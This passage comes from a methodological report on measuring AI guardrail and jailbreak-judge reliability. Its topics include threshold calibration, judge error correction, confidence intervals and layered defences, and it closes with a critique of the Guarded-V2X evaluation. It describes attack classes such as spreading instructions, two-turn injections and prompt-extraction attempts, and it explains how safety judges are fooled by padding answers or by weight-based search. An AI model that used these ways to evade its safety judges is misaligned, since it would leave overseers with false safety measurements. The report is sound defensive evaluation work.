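| Spreading instructions caught, GPT-6 Luna | 11 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| False alarms on new replies, GPT-6 Luna | 70 of 192 | 15 of 192 |
| False alarms on new replies, GPT-6.1 Sol | 98 of 192 | 69 of 192 |

(No instruction spread through GPT-6.1 Sol, so there was nothing for the guardrail to catch.)

The locked threshold raised no false alarms on the calibration replies for either model, but its false-positive rate on new replies was 8% for one model and 36% for the other. If Xiao had reported the calibration figures instead, DonkeyRail would have seemed to have a false-positive rate of zero. An earlier experiment, in which the calibration and test requests shared the same templates, also produced no false alarms, so the new wording or the new formats must be responsible, although Xiao can't say which.

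These rates shouldn't be applied to an ordinary office. In half of the legitimate tasks, the agent had to quote an email or reuse a template, and those tasks produced nearly all the false alarms. The 19 spreading instructions were also variants of a single procedure. The study does show that no threshold would make this guardrail good, because an agent that copies text on request produces the same resemblance as one that is passing on an attack.

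Xiao also found that DonkeyRail's published error rates came from interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting decisions at the threshold. All 21 published configurations had this fault. One had a reported false-positive rate of 50%, but direct counting gave 1.5%.

### Choosing test prompts without looking at the results

Testers can also favour a guardrail by keeping the prompts it handled well. If they instead keep the prompts on which attacks worked best, every attack looks stronger than it is.

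Hong and colleagues kept calibration separate from robustness testing by choosing their prompts before running any attack or defence. They drew 100 harmful prompts from each of three public benchmarks and gave all 300 to 29 unguarded models. Seven judges rated the answers. The researchers then tested defences on the 50 prompts that most often got harmful answers, and attacks on the 50 that least often did. They call this selection "baseline calibration", although it sets no threshold and doesn't involve probabilities.

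The choice used no attack or defence results, so it can't have been tuned to any of the 20 attacks or nine defences compared later. But the choice makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. The first group got harmful answers 89% of the time with no attack, and even the second did 46% of the time, so the set contains few requests that models reliably refuse. The results are better for comparing methods than for estimating how often an attack would succeed against a public service.

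### Shouldn't defenders learn from attacks?

When an attack succeeds, developers should train the guardrail on it rather than leave the guardrail unchanged to keep the experiment clean. They may also use the attack in the next round of calibration. After doing either, they can't use the same attack as evidence that the guardrail resists attack.

It is usually better to train the guardrail on attacks found in robustness testing than to move the threshold to catch them. In the worked example, a lower threshold caught the first attack but also blocked 36% of harmless texts. If retraining instead raised that attack's average score from 2 back to 4, the guardrail would catch it 95% of the time and still block only 1% of harmless texts. A threshold tuned to one collection of attacks may also work badly on another. Fomin found that the best threshold for the same kind of probe ranged from 0.01 to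 0.73 across datasets.

Tuning a guardrail against one attack can make it worse against others. Some of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested compare each prompt with stored examples, and changing those examples to catch more attacks of one class could reduce detection of others. The final test should therefore include new examples of old attack classes as well as new classes.

New examples of a familiar attack class are a weak test on their own, because they may differ from the training examples only in wording. It's better to hold out whole classes. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of language models that screen web traffic, leaves out one class of attack at a time and uses it only in the test, not for training, recalibration or setting thresholds. This works less well for a guard model built on a general language model, since nobody outside the company that trained that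 language model knows which attacks its training data described.

Holding out a class of attacks from training doesn't always lower a detector's score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. When each of four attack classes was left out of training in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted class and raised no false alarms. This is a strong result, but all four classes have the same goal and may resemble one another. The test also doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the detector and adapts to it.

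A developer will want to train the released guardrail on every known attack, which leaves no known class for the final test. One solution is to compare training methods on held-out classes, retrain on everything with the chosen method, and then have people or programs attack the result with methods they develop for the test.

### A protocol

The developer first divides the data into five parts, keeping near-duplicates and texts from the same conversation in the same part. Whole sources should also stay together where possible. The developer then works through the parts in order.

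| Data | What the developer may choose | What the developer then locks |
|---|---|---|
| Training: harmless texts, harmful texts, known attacks | The guardrail's weights | Nothing yet |
| Development: similar texts from other sources | Model version, instructions, treatment of labels such as "controversial" | Everything that affects a score |
| Calibration: harmless texts from expected traffic, plus labelled harmful ones if the scores must be probabilities | Temperature and threshold | The whole guardrail |
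| Validation: fresh ordinary texts | Nothing | The reported error rates |
| Stress test: held-out attack classes and adaptive attackers | Only the attacks | The reported attack results |

The calibration set has a minimum size. Suppose the developer puts the threshold at the highest score among m harmless texts. The true false-positive rate can exceed a budget α only if none of those texts came from the top-scoring share α of all harmless texts, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 5%, so

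m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

That gives 59 texts for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Gao had only 23 usable cases for one test and set no threshold, which was better than reporting a false-positive rate of zero for a monitor that never raised an alarm.

Evaluators should keep a record showing that the thresholds were locked before testing. Gao stored a hash of each threshold file before opening the test data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Gao also kept failed runs instead of repeating them. In a company, it would help if someone outside the development team held the validation texts and the stress-test attacks.

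Some changes mean going back to an earlier stage:

| What changed | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| The guard model's weights or instructions | Calibration |
| The guarded model, if the guardrail is a probe | Calibration, after retraining the probe if its ranking has got worse |
| The kinds of legitimate request that users send | Calibration, with new harmless texts |
| The threshold, after anyone saw validation or attack results | Validation, with fresh texts and then fresh attacks |
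| The training data, to include attacks from the stress test | Training, with new attacks for the final test |

A correction made after the test doesn't have to mean restarting the evaluation if it changes no decisions. Gao changed the alarm rule from "at or above the threshold" to "above the threshold" after the test, checked that every decision stayed the same, and reported the change.

A developer can easily overlook an update to the guarded model because the probe itself hasn't been touched. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model the probes guarded. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who monitored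 only AUROC would have missed these changes. Eight of the ten increases came from a group of mostly raw models turned into chatbots, so a routine update may have a smaller effect.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons in that group, but this works only if the stored prompts really are harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 calibration prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Those ten were enough to fill the top 1% of scores, which determines a 1% threshold, so someone should read the highest-scoring calibration prompts before accepting a new threshold.

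## How much error is in the measured numbers?

A published attack success rate can be wrong even if the developer set every threshold before testing. A judge decides whether each answer was harmful, and judges make mistakes. The test also covers only a small sample of what users and attackers will send.

### People, rules and models as judges

Human labels depend on the instructions given to the labelers, though most studies treat the labels as the truth. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted anything from 3 up as harmful, even if the information was wrong and would not have worked. Anthropic's contests gave marks for specific details, so a confident answer that was nonsense would probably have failed there.

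Human annotators can also misjudge answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) asked two annotators to check 80 harmful answers that had harmless text added around them. They agreed on 75. The other five were all still harmful, and in two of them a polite refusal at the start had misled one annotator.

Having people read hundreds of thousands of answers is too slow and expensive, so testers automate the scoring. The simplest method is to search for refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a success. This is cheap and perfectly consistent, but it counts "Sure, here is a guide" as a success even if no guide follows, and an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal.

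Model judges read the whole answer. Some are general chatbots with grading instructions, and others are classifiers trained for the task. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that the chatbots recognise refusals well but overrate answers that promise help and give none. It also found that a judge trained for the task underrated answers that refuse at first and then comply. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

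The verdict also depends on what the judge sees besides the answer. Hong and colleagues regraded identical answers and found that the attack success rate changed when they gave the judge a different description of the request. Many attacks disguise the request, so the measured rate can depend on whether the tester shows the judge the original or the disguised version.

### Measuring agreement

If 95% of answers are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

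κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned labels at random but kept its own proportion of each label. Suppose a person and a judge each call 50 of 100 answers harmful and agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

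Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers are of one kind. If the person and the judge each call only 6 of the 100 answers harmful and still agree on 90, chance agreement is 0.89 and kappa falls to 0.11. In Gao's check of 80 answers, if one annotator had called all of them harmful and the other 75, kappa would have been zero despite 94% agreement. Gao reported the raw agreement for this reason.

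Kappa also doesn't show which way a judge errs. Flagging harmless answers raises the measured attack success rate and missing harmful ones lowers it, so a tester needs both the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and the share of harmless ones that it flags. Comparing totals is even worse, because it doesn't show whether the judge and people marked the same answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) calls its judge closely consistent with people because people marked 136 of 300 answers unsafe and the judge marked 150, but with those totals they could have disagreed on as few as 14 answers or as many as 286.

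### Model judges compared with people

Gao tested four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and the majority called about 45% of them harmful. Gao published each judge's precision and recall, from which the other columns follow:

| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Attack success rate it would report | Kappa |
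|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 0.06 |

The same answers would therefore give a success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The bottom three judges are small general models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a leading model would probably do much better. The classifier had an advantage because HarmBench assembled these answers to validate it.

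Gao then added harmless text around answers that each judge had correctly flagged. For the three general models, at least one addition reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the answers. For the classifier, the figure was 3.4%, but a search that used its internal weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

The same classifier did far worse in the study by Schwinn and colleagues. They attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 HarmBench requests, and compared four judges with human labels on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Most judges' accuracy was close to chance. On answers to undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because one judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama's answers.

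The paper's finding that judges do little better than chance holds only for hard cases. To save money, the researchers collected human labels only for answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. It also means the study can't show how many harmful answers judges miss overall.

The study does show that a flag can be weak evidence of harm. By its published counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its counts and its description of the ratings both fit 22%.)

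False flags matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One of the five methods tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten flags, and the attack will seem to have worked. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues accounted for false flags and the lowest afterwards. They suggest collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

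Having judges vote is a less promising solution because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests, nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

Other studies report much better agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive attacks in three Indian languages and found kappas between its judge and native speakers of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. The speakers used the same scoring guidelines as the judge, so the kappas measure how well the judge follows the guidelines, not whether the guidelines identify real harm. *MultiBreak* (2026), however, which covers attacks spread over a conversation, found especially low agreement between people and its GPT judge on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Two newer judges then gave success rates about 30% apart on those models.

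A judge's error rate is specific to the combination of judge, attack and guarded model, so testers can't validate their own judge by quoting a kappa from someone else's paper.

### The MLCommons evaluator

Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges for version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, using 921 labelled items and the benchmark's own attacks. The last column of the table below shows the rate of harmful answers each judge would measure for a model whose true rate was 10%.

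| Candidate | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 18% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 23% |

MLCommons chose the first because it considered misses worse than wrong flags. That preference makes sense for a guardrail, but it creates a large upward bias in a measuring instrument. MLCommons describes the evaluator's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

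Version 0.7, published in February 2026, didn't change that. It classifies attacks and describes how to build a benchmark, but MLCommons (2026) says it isn't a benchmark release. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody had yet analysed the evaluator's reliability for each class of attack, so publishing results could mislead readers. MLCommons planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but its benchmark page still lists version 0.5 as a draft release.

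### Correcting for a known judge error

If a tester knows how often a judge errs, simple arithmetic can remove the bias. Let c be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (c − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form.

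Suppose a judge reports an attack success rate of 5%, catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The true rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.023, or about 2.3%. Of 10,000 answers, 230 would be harmful, and the judge would flag 207 of those along with 293 of the 9,770 harmless ones. More than half of the 500 reported successes would therefore be false positives.

Errors of this size can also distort comparisons between models. Gray Swan's chemical-weapons benchmark gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 1.4% and Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%, a fourfold difference. If the judge caught 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones (invented figures), the corrected rates would be 0.4% and 5.3%, a twelvefold difference.

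Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision instead. In the example above, precision is 207 / 500, which gives a corrected rate of 2.1%. This is slightly too low because the method ignores the 23 harmful answers that the judge missed. More seriously, a judge's precision, like a guardrail's, falls when harmful answers are rare. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 84% in Gao's test, where 45% of answers were harmful. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 11% if only 2% of answers were harmful.

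When successes are rare, the result of the Rogan–Gladen correction depends heavily on f. Suppose the 3% comes from a check of 200 harmless answers, six of which the judge flagged. The judge's real rate of wrong flags could then plausibly be between 1.4% and 6.4%. At 1.4%, the true success rate is 4.1%. Above 5%, the formula gives a negative number. By contrast, lowering c from 90% to 80% only raises the answer from 2.3% to 2.6%, so a tester with a limited budget should spend most of it on labelling harmless answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes the uncertainty about the judge in the final confidence interval and suggests how to divide the labelling to keep that interval narrow.

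*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because c − f is then close to zero. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test, c − f is about 5 percentage points, so a one-point error in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by about 19 points.

Error rates measured on one model or attack may not hold for another, as MLCommons' figures show. Its judge called 20.1% of answers to ordinary harmful prompts unsafe, averaged over 39 models. On the labelled set, which included attacks, the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless answers. Applying that error rate to the ordinary prompts would give a corrected unsafe rate of −18%, which is impossible, so the judge must have flagged harmless answers less often on those prompts. Some of the reported drop in safety under attack, the Resilience Gap, may therefore come from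 the judge wrongly flagging more harmless answers when prompts contain attacks.

Finally, the formula can't correct the measured rate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, argues that a reported rate of 0% can't put any limit on the true rate without human labels. The judge may have found no failures because there were none, or because it can't detect them.

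When there are few flags, the best way to correct the count is to have people read every flagged answer. In the example, they would read 500 answers and remove the 293 false flags. Dividing the remaining 207 by the 90% catch rate gives 230 again, without relying on f.

### How much a sample can show

A measured rate has sampling error even if the judge makes no mistakes. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate p from n tries is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly for rare events. With 2 successes in 400 tries, it runs from −0.2% to 1.2%. With no successes, it has zero width, which would mean that success is impossible.

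The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 successes in 400, the Wilson interval is 0.1% to 1.8%. The choice of method matters less for common events. Gao's search reversed 21 of 30 verdicts, for which the paper reports an interval of 54% to 86%, while the Wilson interval is 52% to 83%.

If none of n independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it comes from the same calculation as the minimum size of a calibration set. By this rule, showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 attempts, all of which must fail. If one succeeds, the tester needs about 47,000 attempts to support the same claim.

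When a judge misses harmful answers, the upper limit on their true rate is higher. If the judge flags none of 3,000 answers, the upper limit on the rate of flagged answers is 0.1%, but if it catches only one harmful answer in five, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.5%.

### Twenty wordings of one request

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, and testers' attempts often aren't. Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful requests, rewords each in 20 ways, and finds that all 2,000 attempts fail. Dividing 3 by 2,000 gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the success rate. But a guardrail that blocks one wording of a request will probably block many of the others, so the other 19 wordings add much less information than 19 new requests would. If they added none, the limit would be 3/100, or 3%.

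The truth is usually somewhere between. With m tries per request and a correlation of ρ between tries on the same request, the tester should divide the number of tries by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so 2,000 attempts are equivalent to about 190 independent ones and the limit is 1.6%. A large benchmark can have the same weakness. Goel and colleagues applied every attack to each of 1,200 prompts. This keeps the comparison between attacks fair, but the tens of thousands of attempts still come from the same 1,200 prompts.

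When some attempts succeed, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Put all attempts on the same request into one group.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Keep every attempt in each group.
3. Calculate the success rate.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

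Suppose a test has 50 requests with 20 attempts each. Two requests succeed every time and the other 48 never do, so the success rate is 4%. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent gives a Wilson interval of 3.0% to 5.4%. Resampling by request gives 0% to 10%, which better reflects that every success came from just two requests. If no attempt succeeds, resampling can't estimate the error because every resample would also show zero, but the tester can apply the rule of three to the number of requests.

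A tester can allow for judge error in the same procedure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, did this while resampling its 82 papers 10,000 times. Each time, the researchers also drew new values for the judge's error rates and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. They based these draws on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, where the judge had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The resulting interval covers uncertainty about both the sample of papers and the judge's error rates, but only if the judge's error rates on the labelled pairs also hold for the rest. A jailbreak study could resample requests instead of papers.

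### Rare failures at scale

Even a failure rate of 0.01% means 1,000 failures over ten million harmful attempts. How much they matter depends on the harm, since a single working weapon design could be catastrophic in a way that 1,000 rude poems are not.

Measuring rare failures directly would take an enormous test, so some researchers try to forecast them from smaller tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each prompt's risk, the chance that a randomly generated answer to it will be harmful. If a share q of prompts has a risk above some level, the chance that n new prompts include at least one such prompt is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as for repeated attack attempts.

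The most dangerous prompts may be too rare to appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore extrapolates from the tested prompts most likely to produce harmful behaviour. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Suppose a tester estimates the risk of 1,000 prompts. The risk is above 0.01% for 100 of them, above 0.1% for ten, and above 1% for one. With each tenfold increase in the risk threshold, the number of prompts above it falls by a factor of ten. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 10%. The test probably didn't include one, but 100,000 new prompts would contain about ten.

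The forecast assumes the pattern continues beyond the data, but it can't continue forever because no risk exceeds 100%. One prompt above 1% is also very little evidence for the shape of the curve. The formula assumes future prompts are drawn independently from the same source as the test prompts. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers look for the dangerous prompts and share them, so ten prompts in 100,000 could make up most of what they send.

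Judge error limits how small a risk testers can measure. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe prompt will appear to have a risk of 0.1%, and the tester can't distinguish it from a prompt with a real risk of 0.01%. People would have to check the flagged answers before anyone extrapolates from them.

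## What does one complete four-stage evaluation show?

Dewangan and Msahli evaluated Guarded-V2X, their guardrail for language models that handle road-traffic messages, in all four stages. They reported in August 2026 that none of 500 attacks in the last stage succeeded. The stages are well designed, but the unguarded models withstood nearly all of the same attacks, so the result doesn't show that the guardrail resists attack. Several of the published figures are also inconsistent with one another.

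### The guardrail and the four stages

Guarded-V2X has five layers. The first is a rule filter that checks for suspicious phrases and disguised characters. The second is a small safety classifier that scores the message, and the system blocks the message if the score reaches the threshold. The third layer lets the main language model look things up only in digitally signed documents, and the fourth requires it to answer in a fixed format that software can check. Finally, a panel of automatic reviewers votes on the proposed action. The panel receives the action type, risk score and tool name, but never the message itself, so a malicious message can't give it instructions directly.

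Dewangan and Msahli simulated their data by building 20,000 texts from templates of traffic advisories, operator instructions and maintenance notices, then turning half of them into attacks. They kept 2,000 texts for the final test and used different attack templates for calibration and for stress testing, which many evaluations fail to do.

| Stage | Layers in use | Threshold | Test material | Reported result |
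|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Rule filter, classifier, fixed format | 0.5 | Direct attacks | 55–58% succeeded |
| Calibration | Classifier (all layers for delay) | 0.42 | 2,000 development texts | 2.7% false positives, 2.0% misses, 118 ms delay |
| Validation | Classifier, then the voting panel as well | 0.42 | 2,000 test texts | AUROC 0.94, F1 0.91 |
| Stress test | All five | 0.42 | 500 two-turn attacks | None succeeded |

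### Why 57% and 0% can't be compared

Attack success fell from about 57% in stage one to zero in stage four, but the drop can't be credited to calibration alone because three things changed at once. Dewangan and Msahli lowered the threshold, switched on the remaining layers, and replaced direct attacks, which put the whole malicious instruction in one message, with attacks spread over two turns. They warn readers not to compare the two figures without this context. However, they make the same comparison themselves when they plot attack success by stage and say the plot confirms that risk falls progressively as layers are added.

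The change in attacks could explain the whole drop. Without a guardrail, the models accepted every direct attack but only 0.6% of the two-turn attacks. Running the final system on the direct attacks and the stage-one system on the two-turn attacks would have helped to separate the causes.

In stage one, the partial version of Guarded-V2X did only slightly better than a lightweight guardrail tested on the same attacks. It let through an average of 57% of direct attacks, against 60% for the lightweight guardrail, which only checked the answer's format and blocked forbidden actions. The rule filter and the classifier therefore seem to have added very little.

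That is hard to reconcile with the calibration results. The classifier missed 6.9% of harmful texts at a threshold of 0.55, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 can't make it miss more. Yet more than half of the direct attacks, the simplest kind, got past a system that included it. The stage-one attacks may have been much harder to detect than those in the development data, or the figures may describe different versions of the classifier. The paper also reports conflicting figures for the filter and classifier in stage one, with 7.3% in the text and 55–58% in the tables.

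### None in 500 against three in 500

In the stress test, each unguarded model gave unsafe answers to 3 of the 500 attacks, and Guarded-V2X gave none. If the guardrail made no difference, each of the three failures in a comparison with one unguarded model would be equally likely to come from either model. All three would come from the same model about a quarter of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.25. By the rule of three, a system with no failures in 500 trials could still have a true failure rate of 0.6%, the rate observed in the unguarded models.

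At that rate, showing a convincing difference would take a larger test. Six failures against none would give a p-value of about 0.03, but it would take about 1,000 trials of an unguarded model to produce six failures on average. It would be better to use attacks that usually work without a guardrail. Running 500 of the direct attacks on the finished system would have shown clearly how much it blocks.

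The baseline looks odd because six unguarded models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, each failed on exactly three of the 500 attacks. If their failures were unrelated, the chance of six equal counts would be about 1 in 3,500. Perhaps the same three attacks succeeded against every model, in which case the other 497 provided almost no information about the guardrail.

The zero also applies only to two-turn attacks. Dewangan and Msahli report that attack success stayed below 5% for all kinds of attack combined, including long documents and messages in other languages, but they don't give the counts. They correctly say that a zero in a finite test is no guarantee, but they also describe the result as "complete robustness" against two-turn attacks.

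### Figures that can't all be right

The version of the paper dated August 6, 2026 gives these calibration results:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Misses | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 98.5% | 0.0041 |
| 0.42 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 97.7% | 0.0023 |
| 0.55 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 97.2% | 0.0068 |

Misses fall from 2.4% to 2.0% as the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.42. That can't happen with one classifier and one set of texts, because every harmful text that scores below 0.30 also scores below 0.42. The accuracy in the top row is also impossible, because a classifier that is right on 94.9% of harmless texts and 97.6% of harmful ones must have an overall accuracy between those two figures, whatever the mix of texts.

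The Brier score measures the error in the scores themselves, so moving the threshold shouldn't change it. The printed values are also too low. At a threshold of 0.42, every wrongly blocked text has a squared error of at least 0.42², or 0.18, and every missed text at least 0.58², or 0.34. With 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful development texts, the middle row implies 27 wrong blocks and 20 misses. These errors alone would make the Brier score at least 0.0057, more than twice the printed 0.0023.

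The paper also describes the threshold as calibrated on the training set in one passage and on the development set in another. The difference matters because a threshold that blocks 2.7% of harmless training texts would probably block a larger share of new ones. Even if the threshold came from the development set, 27 wrong blocks in 1,000 are compatible with a true false-positive rate between 1.9% and 3.9%, so the guardrail may exceed its 3% limit.

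The validation figures have a similar problem. On 500 real roadside advisories, to which the researchers added attacks, they report a false-positive rate of 3.1%, a miss rate of 4.2% and an AUROC of 0.89. But catching 95.8% of harmful texts while passing 96.9% of harmless ones requires an AUROC of at least 0.958 × 0.969 = 0.93. On the simulated test set, they report an AUROC of 0.94, but error rates of 2.7% and 2.0% require at least 0.95.

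Those two error rates would also give the classifier an F1 score of about 0.98 on a test set that is half harmful. The reported F1 with the voting panel added is 0.91, which implies roughly four times as many errors. If both figures are right, the panel made the guardrail worse, although Dewangan and Msahli say it improved precision.

The largest contradiction is in the headline result. The paper says that Guarded-V2X cut attack success by 34.1 percentage points compared with GPT-4.5, a relative reduction of 98.6%. This implies that about 35% of attacks on GPT-4.5 succeeded. But the stress test cited for this comparison shows a success rate of only 0.6%, which cannot fall by 34.1 points. Another table lists attack success rates of 8.4% to 11.2% for three rival guardrails, apparently on the same two-turn attacks. If so, adding any of them to an unguarded model would have made attacks at least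 14 times as likely to succeed.

The paper may mix results from different experiments or drafts. An operator shouldn't rely on Guarded-V2X's reported error rates until the researchers publish the individual scores and decisions behind them, though none of this shows that the system works badly.

### Do layers multiply protection?

Dewangan and Msahli calculate the chance that an attack gets past every layer by multiplying the layers' miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would then miss 1% together, but they could miss up to 10% if their failures overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two layers that check the same inputs:

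joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the pair together misses 5.5%, so each layer misses more than half of what the other misses.

A guardrail that ends with a vote may be less reliable than it would be if the voters made mistakes independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites a newer study of code written by language models, in which a majority vote among five programs gave less than half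 the reliability gain that independent failures would have given.

Some pairs of guardrails do seem close to independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested guardrails for AI agents on 560 harmful actions, such as deleting a production database. One guardrail was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models. The table compares two of Yang's pairs with the six-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked.

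| Layers | Separate miss rates | Expected if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang: rules and a guard model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Yang: two guard models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed: six layers, no guard model | 65–75% each | 14% | 57% |

(For the six layers, the figures are attack success rates, which also reflect the guarded model's own refusals.)

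Yang's results suggest combining different kinds of guardrail instead of adding a second guard model. But the study didn't include attackers who adapted, and although it found no clear link between the rules' misses and the guard models' misses, it couldn't establish that the two were independent. The rules also missed 53% of a separate collection of 87 harmful actions they weren't written for, so even an independent layer can be too weak to help much.

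Improving a layer may not help the system either. Yang added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, counting actions referred to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three guard models had let through.

Adaptive attackers make the calculation even less reliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed also predicted the attack success rate against their six layers from how much the layers' failures overlapped when each was attacked alone. This method allows for correlation, but it gave 47%, well below the measured 57%. They also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

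Dewangan and Msahli acknowledge that multiplication gives an optimistic estimate when failures are correlated, but argue that the stress test suggests joint failures are rare. The test can't support this, because at most three or so of the 500 attacks would have succeeded without any layers. To measure overlap, they would need to take attacks that succeed without layers, send the same ones through each layer separately, and record which layers missed each one.

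### Measuring delay

A guardrail that must approve a message before the system continues also makes the user wait. Wang and colleagues measure the added delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. An average can hide a minority of very slow responses, so Dewangan and Msahli use the 95th percentile, the delay that 95% of messages don't exceed.

The paper reports two delays and explains why readers shouldn't mix them. The guardrail takes 118 ms at the 95th percentile. In the stress test, which used large models running centrally, the whole response took 4.10 seconds with Guarded-V2X and between 4.07 and 4.77 seconds without it. Giving only the whole-response times would make the guardrail seem to add almost no delay. Subtracting the unguarded times from the guarded time doesn't isolate the guardrail's delay, because the unguarded times come from several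 different models. Isolating it requires running the same model with and without the guardrail.

The choice of percentile can decide whether a guardrail meets its latency limit. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, reports a delay of 60 ms at the 90th percentile and 571 ms at the 95th. About a tenth of requests need a second check, and the 90th percentile narrowly excludes them. The average delay, 104 ms, is too high to represent the fast requests and too low to represent the slow ones.

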